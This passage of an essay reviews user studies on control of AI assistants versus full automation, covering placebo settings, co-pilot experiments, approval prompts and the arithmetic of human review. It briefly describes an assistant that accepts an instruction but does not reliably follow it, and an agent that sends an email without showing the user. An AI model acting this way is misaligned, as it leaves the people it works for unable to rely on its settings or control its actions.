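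Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested the idea again with 762 US adults to find out what caused the effect. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider, some a placebo slider and some no setting. Of those with no setting, half saw the posts in chronological order and half saw them shuffled. Another group had a button that swapped the first two threads, which gave them something to click but hardly changed the feed.

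With these groups, the researchers could test four possible explanations, each of which predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people expect the slider to improve the feed, so they see an improvement | People who use either slider feel more in control, and are therefore more satisfied | Supported, with a small effect |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | People who click are more satisfied, even with the swap button | Not supported |
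| Sovereignty: people value being able to take control, even if they don't | People with a slider are more satisfied even if they never touch it | Not supported |
| Randomness: a shuffled feed is more varied and surprising | People prefer a shuffled feed to a chronological one, even with no slider | Not supported |

The evidence for expectations is indirect. Hsu and colleagues did not ask people what they expected from the slider, because asking could have changed their expectations. People also chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

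The effects were much smaller than in 2018. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability that a person would report feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Satisfaction differed most between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no setting, by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. The true difference was very probably below 0.45 points.

Those figures include everyone in each group, but only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. If the whole 0.13-point difference came from the people who used the working slider, they would have gained about 0.4 points each. This estimate is rough and has a wide margin of error, but it shows that the average could understate the effect on people who used the slider. In follow-up tests with 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds, more than 60% of those with a slider used it. The working slider still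 made no difference to average satisfaction, so low use alone is unlikely to explain the smaller effect.

Hsu and colleagues suggest another reason. In the 2018 experiment, people saw ten posts at a time and could see more only by moving the slider, so even a slider that shuffled the feed was useful. In the 2025 experiment, everyone could keep scrolling. Part of the original placebo effect may therefore have come from the slider showing people new posts, even though it didn't do what its label said.

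In the follow-up tests, people who had a slider but did not use it felt more in control than people with no slider, but they were no more satisfied. When they said they felt in control, they may have meant that they could change the feed, while people who used the slider may have meant that they had changed it. A designer who measures only whether users feel in control could therefore overestimate how much a slider improves satisfaction.

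In the main experiment, people who felt more in control were more satisfied. An increase of one standard deviation in the feeling of control was associated with roughly double the odds of a high satisfaction rating. But people rated both after seeing the feed, and those who enjoyed the posts may have been more inclined to say they had felt in control. The link therefore does not prove that feeling more in control increases satisfaction.

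Research on lotteries and similar choices gives further reason to doubt that controls have much effect when they change nothing. Psychologists long believed that people who pick their own lottery ticket feel more likely to win, an error known as the illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, which found that having a choice rarely made people more optimistic unless it improved their chances. In the exceptions, some people already believed that one of the identical options was better, and the choice let them act on that belief.

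Those experiments measured how likely people thought a good outcome was, and someone may enjoy choosing a ticket without thinking it will win. They are still evidence against the idea that people are easily fooled into believing they have influence. The two-point limit in the forecasting experiment falls between a real control and an empty one, since it worked as promised but could hardly affect the bonus. It made more people choose the model, but Dietvorst and colleagues measured satisfaction only under the ten-point limit and under no limit, so their results don't show whether a nearly useless control would also have made people happier.

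### Whether fake controls are acceptable

A fake control deceives the user, and a small increase in satisfaction does little to justify that. Hsu and colleagues note that some pedestrian crossings and lifts already have buttons that do nothing, which people defend by saying that little is at stake. They also describe rare cases in which a user might approve of the deception afterwards, such as a platform pretending to have no new posts to help someone stop scrolling through bad news. But they consider fake controls in social media rarely ethical, because people use a feed for different purposes and may rely on its settings to judge what they read.

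Companies that offer fake settings also risk legal trouble and the loss of users' trust. Facebook had a setting that seemed to restrict data to a user's friends, but the company still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used. Facebook was sued and settled for $5 billion. People who discover that one setting is fake may stop trusting the others, including those that work.

Fake controls are more dangerous in a co-pilot than in a feed. If the manager's "cancel" button did not stop the assistant from sending the report, she would be better off without the button, because she would then know she needed another safeguard.

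A co-pilot can also have an unintended placebo control. The manager might tell her assistant never to blame a supplier, and the assistant might accept the instruction but not follow it reliably. If the next few reports happen not to mention suppliers, she has no reason to suspect a problem. A Twitter user who is wrong about a slider sees some less popular posts, but the manager may stop checking for the mistake she tried to prevent. Developers can reduce that risk by testing whether a setting changes the output and showing the user where the assistant has applied it.

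## Satisfaction with AI co-pilots compared with full automation

The forecasting experiments did not show whether people still prefer control when full automation would save them time. To find out, researchers have to let people try both a co-pilot and full automation on the same kind of work.

### Two assistants for spreadsheets and web design

Anjali Khurana and three colleagues compared AI co-pilots with full automation in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*. They built two assistants that worked inside Google Sheets and Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps.

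AutoCopilot was the fully automated version. The user typed a request, and AutoCopilot inferred what the user wanted, chose a matching function from a prepared set and ran it. GuidedCopilot gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the buttons to look for. It also offered to carry out routine steps, such as sorting a column or drawing a frame. The user could accept or decline the offer, and could correct any details that GuidedCopilot had misread before accepting.

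Twenty people used both versions in both programs. One spreadsheet task was to find the top five products and chart their sales by region. One Figma task was to design a page with a login section and a product display. About half the participants used spreadsheets often, but none had ever used Figma.

Of the 20 participants, 18 felt more in control with GuidedCopilot in Sheets, and 16 did in Figma. It also made 18 feel more productive in Sheets and 14 in Figma. One participant said AutoCopilot seemed to have "a mind of its own". The results of their work differed just as sharply between the two co-pilots.

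| Measure | GuidedCopilot | AutoCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the task completed in Sheets | 88.5% | 35.0% |
| Average share of the task completed in Figma | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| People who finished in Sheets | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| People who finished in Figma | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Accuracy of the completed part in Sheets | 82% | 12% |
| Accuracy of the completed part in Figma | 40% | 5% |
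| Trial-and-error attempts in both programs | 89 | 192 |

Nobody finished a task with AutoCopilot, so the study cannot show whether users liked having control or just disliked failure. The researchers let AutoCopilot make mistakes because commercial assistants make them too. It tended to fail when a request needed several operations, and the researchers had chosen tasks that did. For example, when a user wanted to highlight the quantities above 40 in one column, it might colour the whole sheet.

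About three-quarters of the trial-and-error attempts with AutoCopilot (144) involved undoing its mistakes, while only about 13 attempts with GuidedCopilot involved correcting the automation. Excluding these corrections, people made 48 attempts with AutoCopilot and 76 with GuidedCopilot, where they mostly adjusted things like sizes and colours to their liking. Six participants gave up on AutoCopilot altogether.

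GuidedCopilot also differed from the other version by teaching people how to use the software and running on a newer language model. Khurana and colleagues scored people on whether they found and applied the right features in the right order, which favours the assistant that explains those features. They acknowledge that they did not test the effects of automation and guidance separately. Their questionnaire covered usefulness, control and learning, so it is only indirect evidence of overall satisfaction.

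*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) compared an assistant that guides users through an interface with an agent that works alone. Participants with the guide got every task right, while the agent was faster but got only 79.2% right. The researchers collected no user ratings of the agent, so the comparison doesn't show which one people would prefer.

### How to tell a liking for control from a dislike of failure

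A better experiment would vary control and success separately. Some people would steer the assistant and others would hand over the task, and the assistant would succeed for half of each group. If people value control for its own sake, those who steer should be more satisfied even when the assistant succeeds. If they only dislike failure, the two groups should be equally satisfied when it succeeds.

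The co-pilot and fully automated versions would need the same language model and the same instructions. People who hand over the task should also be free to do something else while they wait.

Keeping the results equal is difficult because people steer towards what they like. If the sales manager guides her assistant and a colleague lets his run on its own, her report may suit her better than his suits him, even if an outsider would rate the two the same. Tasks with one correct answer, such as recording an expense, largely avoid this problem. But people have little reason to steer such tasks, so an experiment that used them would miss one of the main benefits of a co-pilot.

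*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how much control participants had over an agent writing discussion messages on their behalf. Some participants had to approve or edit every message, others had a say only when the agent detected a risk, and the rest could only watch. A researcher could use the same three levels to study satisfaction.

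### A trip planner that users steer by clicking

In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured satisfaction directly. DuetUI builds an interface around the user's task and changes it as the user works. Someone who types "I want to go to Barcelona for a trip" first gets buttons for different kinds of holiday, then a plan made up of cards they can reorder. If they filter the accommodation for bed and breakfasts, DuetUI treats that as a preference and looks for more of them, so the user can guide it without writing another request.

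Twenty-four people each did three tasks with both DuetUI and Stitch, a Google program that designs interfaces through conversation. On a five-point scale, they rated DuetUI higher for satisfaction with the AI (3.84 against 3.44), satisfaction with the task (3.70 against 3.25) and sense of control (3.86 against 3.33). The tasks took about three minutes with either program, so time savings do not explain DuetUI's higher ratings.

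Participants' preference for DuetUI over Stitch may not have come from control. DuetUI let people use menus and sliders where Stitch made them type, and it divided the task into stages. It also produced something closer to what they needed. One participant said that DuetUI "basically gives me the plan directly", whereas Stitch designed a program they would then have to use to solve the problem. Someone who wants a travel plan has good reason to prefer the plan to a mock-up of a travel app, regardless of how much control each system gives them.

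Stitch is not fully automated, because users can ask it for changes. Xu and colleagues had also built a version of DuetUI that was closer to full automation, which went through the same stages in a single pass without responding to what the user did. They did not include this version in the user study, but they had experts rate its output. The experts gave the full version 4.11 out of 5 and the single-pass version 3.80, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

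Some participants also felt that DuetUI was steering them. Four disliked having to follow the AI's reasoning, and one said the "forced sense of structure" spoiled the pleasure of casual browsing. An interface with many controls can still limit what people do if the system decides which controls to show.

### When the automation works equally well

A few experiments vary only the user's control and keep the quality of the system's work the same. Honeycutt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a program that recommended academic papers. People who could adjust how the program weighted different factors found the same recommendations more relevant, so having control seems to have improved their opinion of the output.

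*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* tests satisfaction more directly. You and Zhou compared three versions of the medication assistant mentioned earlier, all using the same process to recognise medicines. One recorded each dose only after the user confirmed it. Another recorded the dose at once but let the user undo the entry. The fully automatic version started the recognition itself and offered neither confirmation nor undo. The table shows the results for the 32 people who tried all three, with ratings on a five-point scale.

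| Measure | Confirm first | Record, with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Feeling of interruption | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

People were clearly less satisfied with the fully automatic version, although it interrupted them least. The difference in satisfaction between confirming actions and undoing them was small enough that it could be due to chance. Since undoing takes effort only when something is wrong, designers may be able to keep users satisfied without asking them to approve every routine action.

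This is the best evidence here that people dislike full automation even when it works as well as the alternatives, but it comes from a single session with placebos or empty containers. Someone who takes four medicines a day might value the saved effort more after a month. Participants also gave these ratings after trying all three versions, so the missing undo button would have been easy to notice. They found the automatic version no less useful than the other two.

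Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, showed each person only one of two versions of a travel assistant, so participants did not compare them side by side. The participants were employed adults in Germany (451 according to the abstract, 462 in the analysis), and each played an employee requesting a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version of the chatbot submitted the request as soon as it had the details, while the other listed the details and waited for approval. Both used the same language model.

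The extra step made very little difference. When Hennekeuser and colleagues analysed trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness together, the two groups differed slightly. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 21. They found no reliable difference on any of the five ratings taken separately, not even on autonomy, which included the statement "I could control how the tasks were done". Age and gender predicted the ratings better than the extra step did. Younger people found the chatbot more transparent and useful, and men found it more useful than women did.

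The experiment didn't measure satisfaction. More people also left the automatic group before finishing the survey (135 compared with 107), so some of the least satisfied participants may be missing from the results. But the result fits Horvitz's rule for when an assistant should ask the user, because participants had just typed the details they were approving and nobody was going to travel.

People care more about approving an agent's action when it affects someone else. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing it to the student. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk. They also rated how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting, averaging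 4.65 out of 5 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review.

Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", when users accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had asked permission before acting. The email task also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for every other task, so weaker output may explain some of the students' lower trust in the agent on that task. Weaker output is less likely to explain why 18 of them asked for a preview. No group received a preview, so the study doesn't show how much more satisfied it would have made them.

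These experiments suggest that people dislike being unable to correct an action, and that an approval prompt gives them little benefit when there is nothing to correct. None of the experiments combines a capable agent, equally good results, a direct rating of satisfaction and real freedom to do something else.

### Feeling in control and feeling satisfied

People can be satisfied with an assistant without feeling that they control it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that 153 chatbot users rated their satisfaction at 4.22 out of 5 and their control at only 3.33. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.32, so differences in perceived control accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in satisfaction. The gap between the averages is harder to interpret because people may agree more readily with statements about satisfaction.

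People who are given more control over an AI assistant don't necessarily feel more in control. In *Trust and Perceived Control in Burnout Support Chatbots*, Degachi, Al Owayyed and Tielman (2023) tested a chatbot that suggested three goals to students and recent graduates, two of them deliberately irrelevant. Some participants could correct the goals, while others could only accept or reject them. The researchers could compare perceived control for only 23 people, and the results were about equally consistent with an effect and with no effect. The chatbot often misunderstood what people typed, which may have affected their sense of control more than whether they could edit a goal.

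Among participants with complete answers, those who felt more in control were more likely to think the chatbot meant well (a correlation of 0.45). The links with competence (0.29) and general trust (0.22) were weaker and could be due to chance. Degachi and colleagues conclude that perceived control improved people's view of the chatbot's intentions, but a correlation alone can't establish cause. A chatbot that happened to understand someone well would seem both easier to control and more caring. Of the 26 participants who gave a view on being able to correct the chatbot, 20 wanted or valued the feature.

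Autonomous software can also provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom. Oh, Nah and Yang, in *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, surveyed 297 people about AI applications they already used. People who saw an application as more autonomous felt more threatened and resistant, but they also found it more personalised. These two tendencies cancelled out in their attitudes to AI.

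Reactance may not reduce satisfaction. In *Artificial intelligence and the new forms of interaction*, Pizzi, Scarpi and Pantano (2021) ran two studies of digital shopping assistants with 400 participants. Whether the shopper or the system started the assistant did not by itself trigger the reactions that led to satisfaction. Assistants that did not look human provoked more reactance. Shoppers who felt reactance found choosing harder, but were then more certain of their choice and ultimately more satisfied. This may be because people who resist an assistant think harder about what they want. The result may not apply outside shopping when an assistant has already acted, for example by sending an email, because the annoyed user then has no choice left to think about.

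### Who wants control, and when

Few people want to delegate everything to an automated system or do everything by hand. When Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students, most of them in computer science, 6% wanted the first and 5% the second. Another 42% were comfortable sharing control with the system, and 33% preferred to do most of the work themselves with occasional help. Preferences also depend on the task and people's reasons for doing it.

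High stakes do not always make people want more control. In the OpenClaw study, the task with the highest stakes was to identify the right version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing. Students least wanted to give approval on this task (2.40), because the agent only gave advice and they could check the file before handing it in. The email had lower stakes, but the agent acted on it and nobody could take it back. A user may therefore be happy to let an assistant work alone on something important, as long as she takes the final step herself.

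People also want more say over large or open-ended tasks. In *Waypoint* (2026), 16 people tried a plan format for coding agents that let them comment on, edit or reject each part. One participant usually skipped planning for small features but would use Waypoint for large ones that affected many files. Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan alone than a plan in the comparison format (3.88 versus 3.38 out of 5). Control at the start can therefore make people more willing to give it up later, at least by their own account. For simple tasks, such controls can get in the way, as one DuetUI user complained.

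Expertise can lead people to prefer either automation or control. Six of the 20 participants in the study by Khurana and colleagues preferred AutoCopilot, mostly men who worked in computer science. One explained that he was a professional who did not care how to make shapes in Figma and wanted a template he could improve. He gave up control over the steps but still expected to control the result. None of these professionals had used Figma before, so their confidence probably came from experience fixing software. They liked full automation less in Sheets, where they found complex formulas harder to fix.

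People who know the software well may also want a co-pilot, but with fewer instructions. In a follow-up with ten people using Photoshop, the four experienced users liked a version of GuidedCopilot that skipped steps they had already completed. Beginners liked being able to move back and forth between steps. Oh and colleagues found that people with a stronger sense of their own agency felt more threatened as AI became more autonomous, which is another reason confident users may resist automation.

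Wanting to learn is a separate reason to stay involved. Sixteen of the 20 people who used GuidedCopilot said it helped them learn the steps, and half used what they had learned in later tasks. Eleven felt dependent on AutoCopilot and doubted they could do similar work without it. Someone who needs one web page may not mind that dependence, but a new designer has good reason to choose GuidedCopilot, even though it is slower and even if AutoCopilot never fails.

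Control also takes effort, and some people have little patience or energy for it. One participant over 55 preferred AutoCopilot because "my patience is not high". In the medication study, some older adults with poor memory, weak eyesight or a hand tremor preferred full automation because each confirmation was another thing to remember or small button to press. Confirmations meant to protect their independence could make the system harder for them to use without help.

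*From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes a programmer using a screen reader who had a coding agent do an Excel task without opening Excel. The agent accidentally emptied the file, and he had to make a copy by hand before he could continue. He needed a way to recover his work, but step-by-step control would have meant using the interface he was trying to avoid.

People can find constant control tiring. In *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026), 25 people compared three prototypes of a study assistant that adapts to the learner's mood. They liked the control in the manual version but said constant adjustments "interrupted the flow" of studying. They rated the automatic version highest for simplicity, though some felt "not in control". The third version, which made suggestions and let the user decide, scored well for both transparency (4.44 out of 5) and control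 (4.20).

People who took over because AutoCopilot coloured the wrong cells may gladly hand the job to an agent that colours the right ones. People who enjoy the work, want to learn, or have to answer for an email sent in their name have less reason to give up control when the agent improves. Designers should ask users why they want control as well as how much they want, because the amount alone doesn't distinguish these groups.

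## Whether user control improves results

People who keep control of an AI system may be more satisfied and still produce worse work. The quality of the work depends largely on how often the AI is right on its own and how well people can tell its mistakes from its successes.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the sales manager's AI assistant copies 1,000 figures from invoices into a table and gets 800 right. The manager checks them all. She corrects half of the 200 wrong figures but also introduces errors into 5% of the right ones, perhaps because she misreads an invoice or remembers an old price. She gains 100 correct figures and loses 40, so 860 are right when she finishes.

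A year later, a better assistant gets 980 of the 1,000 figures right. If she checks as well as before, she fixes 10 of the 20 errors but makes 49 correct figures wrong. That leaves 941 correct, 39 fewer than if she had left the table alone.

In general, let a be the probability that the AI is right, d the share of its errors that the user fixes, and f the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. The final accuracy is

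a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review helps if the manager fixes more than she spoils, which is true when a is below d/(d + f). Her threshold is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. The table compares her with two other imaginary reviewers.

| AI's accuracy alone | The manager (fixes 50%, spoils 5%) | An expert (fixes 80%, spoils 1%) | A poor reviewer (fixes 20%, spoils 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77.0% | 91.4% | 65.0% |
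| 80% | 86.0% | 95.2% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 98.6% | 93.5% |
| Review stops helping at | 90.9% | 98.8% | 80.0% |

When an AI is very accurate, avoiding new errors matters more than fixing existing ones. Even if the manager caught all 20 errors, only 95.1% of the figures would end up correct, because she would still spoil 49 correct ones. To do no worse than the AI alone, she can spoil no more than about 1% of the correct figures. A designer could therefore help her more by showing the invoice next to any figure she is about to overwrite than by urging her to look harder for mistakes.

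As an assistant becomes more accurate, users are likely to catch a smaller share of its errors, because the remaining errors are probably harder to spot and people check less when they seldom find anything. When the assistant is usually wrong, almost any review helps. The spreadsheet users did much better with GuidedCopilot, but the automation it was compared with rarely got a task right.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. At 98% accuracy, the manager fixes 10 figures and introduces errors into 49, so her review is still worthwhile if an error she fixes would have done at least five times as much harm as one she introduces. That is plausible if she mostly catches figures that are wrong by a factor of a thousand and mostly introduces errors of a few cents.

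The formula works only for tasks whose right answer doesn't depend on the user, such as copying an invoice total. It doesn't work for explaining a weak month to the board, because the right explanation depends partly on what the manager wants to say, and improving an assistant's accuracy on invoices doesn't make it better at predicting that.

The user's knowledge of what is wanted therefore keeps its value as the assistant becomes more skilled, unless the assistant gets the same information another way, such as from the warehouse's incident report or her corrections to last quarter's draft.

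### People with AI against the better of the two

Experiments broadly agree with the arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39).

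The combination still did better than people without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. These two results are compatible. Suppose people can tell a fake hotel review from a genuine one 60% of the time, an AI can do it 90% of the time, and people who see the AI's answer get 80% right. Seeing the AI's answer makes people 20 percentage points more accurate, but they are still 10 points less accurate than the AI alone.

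Combining people and AI produced better results than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them also tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on open-ended tasks such as creating content. In a decision, the user can often only accept or overrule the AI's answer, which is the situation the formula describes. A writer can also keep the AI's good paragraphs and add what only the writer knows.

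Most of those studies used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had results from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

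That second figure is much less certain than the first. Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. Results varied widely between experiments. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models in it tend to be older than the ones people use now. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, although a second AI system re-examined the numbers extracted from another 30 and found no errors.

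Comparing the combination with the better of the user or the AI alone is also a demanding test, because researchers can pick the winner after seeing the scores. A user usually has to decide whether to rely on the AI before she knows which of them would do better, so the combination may be a sensible hedge even if it does worse on average than the best choice in hindsight.

In the update, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, such as by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since they compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. But it makes sense, because if the assistant collects the figures and the manager explains why March was weak, neither spends much time overruling the other on something the other does better.

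### How much involvement, and when

*HAS-Bench* tests the effect of human involvement more directly by giving an agent the same tasks with different levels of participation. The table shows how often the agent succeeded when it ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Tasks | Agent works alone | Equal partnership | Human leads and volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
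| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |

On the research tasks, equal partnership raised the number of successes from 4 to 20, and greater human involvement raised it to 21. With greater involvement, the agent solved eight tasks it had failed in the equal partnership but failed seven it had solved. In coding, it gained 19 tasks and lost 6. The losses came from information that arrived too early, repeated what the agent already had or distracted it. In the most involved version, the human volunteered prepared information at a fixed moment, whatever the agent was doing, so the levelling-off may reflect bad timing as much as a limit on how much involvement helps.

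No people took part in these tests. GPT-4.1 also played the human and judged the results. The researchers gave the simulated humans roles and information that the agent lacked, so the jump from 13.3% to 66.7% mainly shows how much an agent can gain from a partner who knows what is missing and patiently supplies it. In terms of the formula, such a partner fixes a lot and spoils little. Real users are less reliable, and even with simulated users, changing the personality shifted the success rate on research tasks by up to 33 percentage points.

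The benefit also depended on the model. Help from a simulated human doubled Claude Sonnet 4's success rate in coding, from 26.1% to 52.2%, but the model solved none of the research tasks with or without help. It usually submitted a finished proposal after very little interaction. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gained almost nothing from help in any domain. All the models tested are well behind current ones, which may need less help but may also make better use of it.

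The benchmark separates three things a human can do: answer questions, comment on the work, and approve or refuse actions. When information was missing, answering questions turned the most failed tasks into successes (48%). When the work needed repeated checking, comments did so most often (31%). Approval worked best only for tasks with actions that required permission. Agents that had to ask for approval never took those actions without it, whereas agents that could only ask questions or receive comments avoided unauthorized actions about half the time.

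That perfect score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the benchmark counted an action as safe if the human had approved it, even unwisely. Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through, and their sessions would also have counted as safe by this measure.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. It wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither. The table shows how often the result was correct.

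| Task | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights (correct plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
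| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages could be due to chance, but two tasks show when control helps. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Participants could fix this only by editing the plan, and a few did. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who could step in at that point raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, while editing the plan did not help.

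Editing made plans worse when they were already correct. Experts would have rated all three correct plans 5 out of 5, but after editing, the plans averaged between 4.3 and 4.8. The agent set alarms correctly 95% of the time on its own, but only 75% of the time when people edited the plan and could not correct the steps afterwards. The formula predicts this kind of loss when the agent is very accurate. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one.

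Involvement also made the work more demanding, and it didn't help people judge whether the agent had succeeded. In every group, people were right only about two-thirds of the time.

He and colleagues made the test harder for users than everyday use would be. Plans had to follow a strict format, so some of the damage came from people who understood the task but broke a rule about how to number or divide the steps. Participants also worked from written instructions for someone else's trip or bank account, so they lacked one of the best reasons to edit a plan, which is to add their own preferences.

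### When the AI leads

If people are poor at organising an agent's work but good at knowing what they want, the AI could organise the work and ask for their preferences. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, built such a system on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The system divides a task into steps and calls on the user much as an agent calls a search engine. It asks for a preference, a judgment or permission when a decision needs one, then continues the task.

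Thirty-two people tried it, half of them planning trips and half writing story outlines. Each person also did a similar task with an ordinary chat assistant, where the user had to decide what to ask for next. Each session lasted 15 minutes.

| Measure | AI leads | User leads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Quality of stories, scored by a language model (out of 100) | 68.4 | 58.6 |
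| Comparisons won by stories, judged by people | 61% | 37% |
| Mental effort in story writing | 70.6 | 87.9 |
| Usability in travel planning (out of 100) | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| Usability in story writing (out of 100) | 79.8 | 60.2 |

People did better work with less effort, and liked the system more, when they were not in charge of the process. One participant said the ordinary assistant left them with a "management burden". But some felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where users can review their progress.

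The AI-led system may have done better for reasons other than its leadership. It drew on a profile of each participant's skills, preferences and permissions, and was instructed to guide and encourage them. An assistant that asked the same questions but let the user set the order of work might have done just as well. The study also did not test GPT-4o alone, so it is unclear how much the users' answers contributed to the result.

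The system is also closer to co-pilot design than its name suggests. In travel planning, the user still stated her preferences, settled trade-offs such as comfort against cost, and chose between options that met the requirements. She gave up deciding what happened next, which may be the part of control people miss least.

A larger experiment separates these factors better. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to invent new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or sensors. For one group, GPT-4.1 fully rewrote each person's short idea, which they could then edit. A second group received suggestions to work into the idea themselves. A third was shown alternative ideas from other fields, then asked questions to help develop one. The rest had a plain chatbot or no AI. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the results.

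| Kind of help | Quality of the idea | Feeling of ownership (out of 7) | Mental effort (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 5.03 | 41 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 5.71 | 60 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Plain chatbot | 2.70 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only rewriting and questions clearly led to better ideas than working without AI, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, and the two methods improved quality by almost exactly the same amount. User control was therefore neither necessary for a good idea nor enough to produce one. People could use the plain chatbot however they liked, but their ideas were no better than those of people without AI.

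Questions also made people feel that the idea was more their own, and led to more varied ideas than rewriting did. Variety matters to a company that collects a hundred ideas and hopes a few will be unusual, though not to someone who needs only one good idea. However, effort was 50% higher with questions than with rewriting.

Maier and colleagues call the version with questions "human-led", while Tang and colleagues call their system "AI-led", but in both the software decides when to ask and the person supplies the substance. The benefit in both experiments seems to have come from good questions at the right moment, so the labels are a poor guide to what helped.

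### Feeling and result

In the car experiment, the people who had no AI felt most strongly that their ideas were their own, but their ideas got the lowest ratings. How people feel about their work or an assistant can be a poor guide to how good it is.

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) had 112 people answer nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. They could search the manual themselves, ask an assistant that looked up passages in it, or do both. Without knowing it, each person had an assistant based on one of three Llama models, with about 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters.

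People with an assistant were more accurate than the same assistant working alone, whatever its size. They mostly began by pasting in the question, and if that failed, they split it up or gave the assistant a relevant passage they had found. The comparison somewhat favours the users, because the assistant alone got only one attempt. Still, it shows that even when a question has a right answer, a user can help by trying again when the first answer looks wrong.

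People with the smallest model got clearly fewer answers right than the others, but they were just as pleased with it. On an overall rating of the assistant, the smallest model scored 7.0, the middle one 4.4 and the largest 7.7. The middle model got the worst ratings even though it was about as accurate as the largest. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they had to judge the assistant by how it came across. Many users of co-pilots also don't know which answers are correct, at least until someone finds a mistake.

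The best-known case of users misjudging how much AI helped them concerns speed. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers who worked on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers controlled how they used it. They thought it made them faster, but tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%, according to a later update (METR, 2026). The programmers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed that AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

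One possible reason is that work requiring less effort seems to take less time. In the Human Tool experiment, story writers agreed more strongly that time had flown by when the AI led, although both sessions were the same length. METR's trial shows that people in charge of an assistant can be wrong about whether it is helping. But the trial compared working with AI to working without it, so it does not show whether the programmers would have been faster if they had handed over whole tasks.

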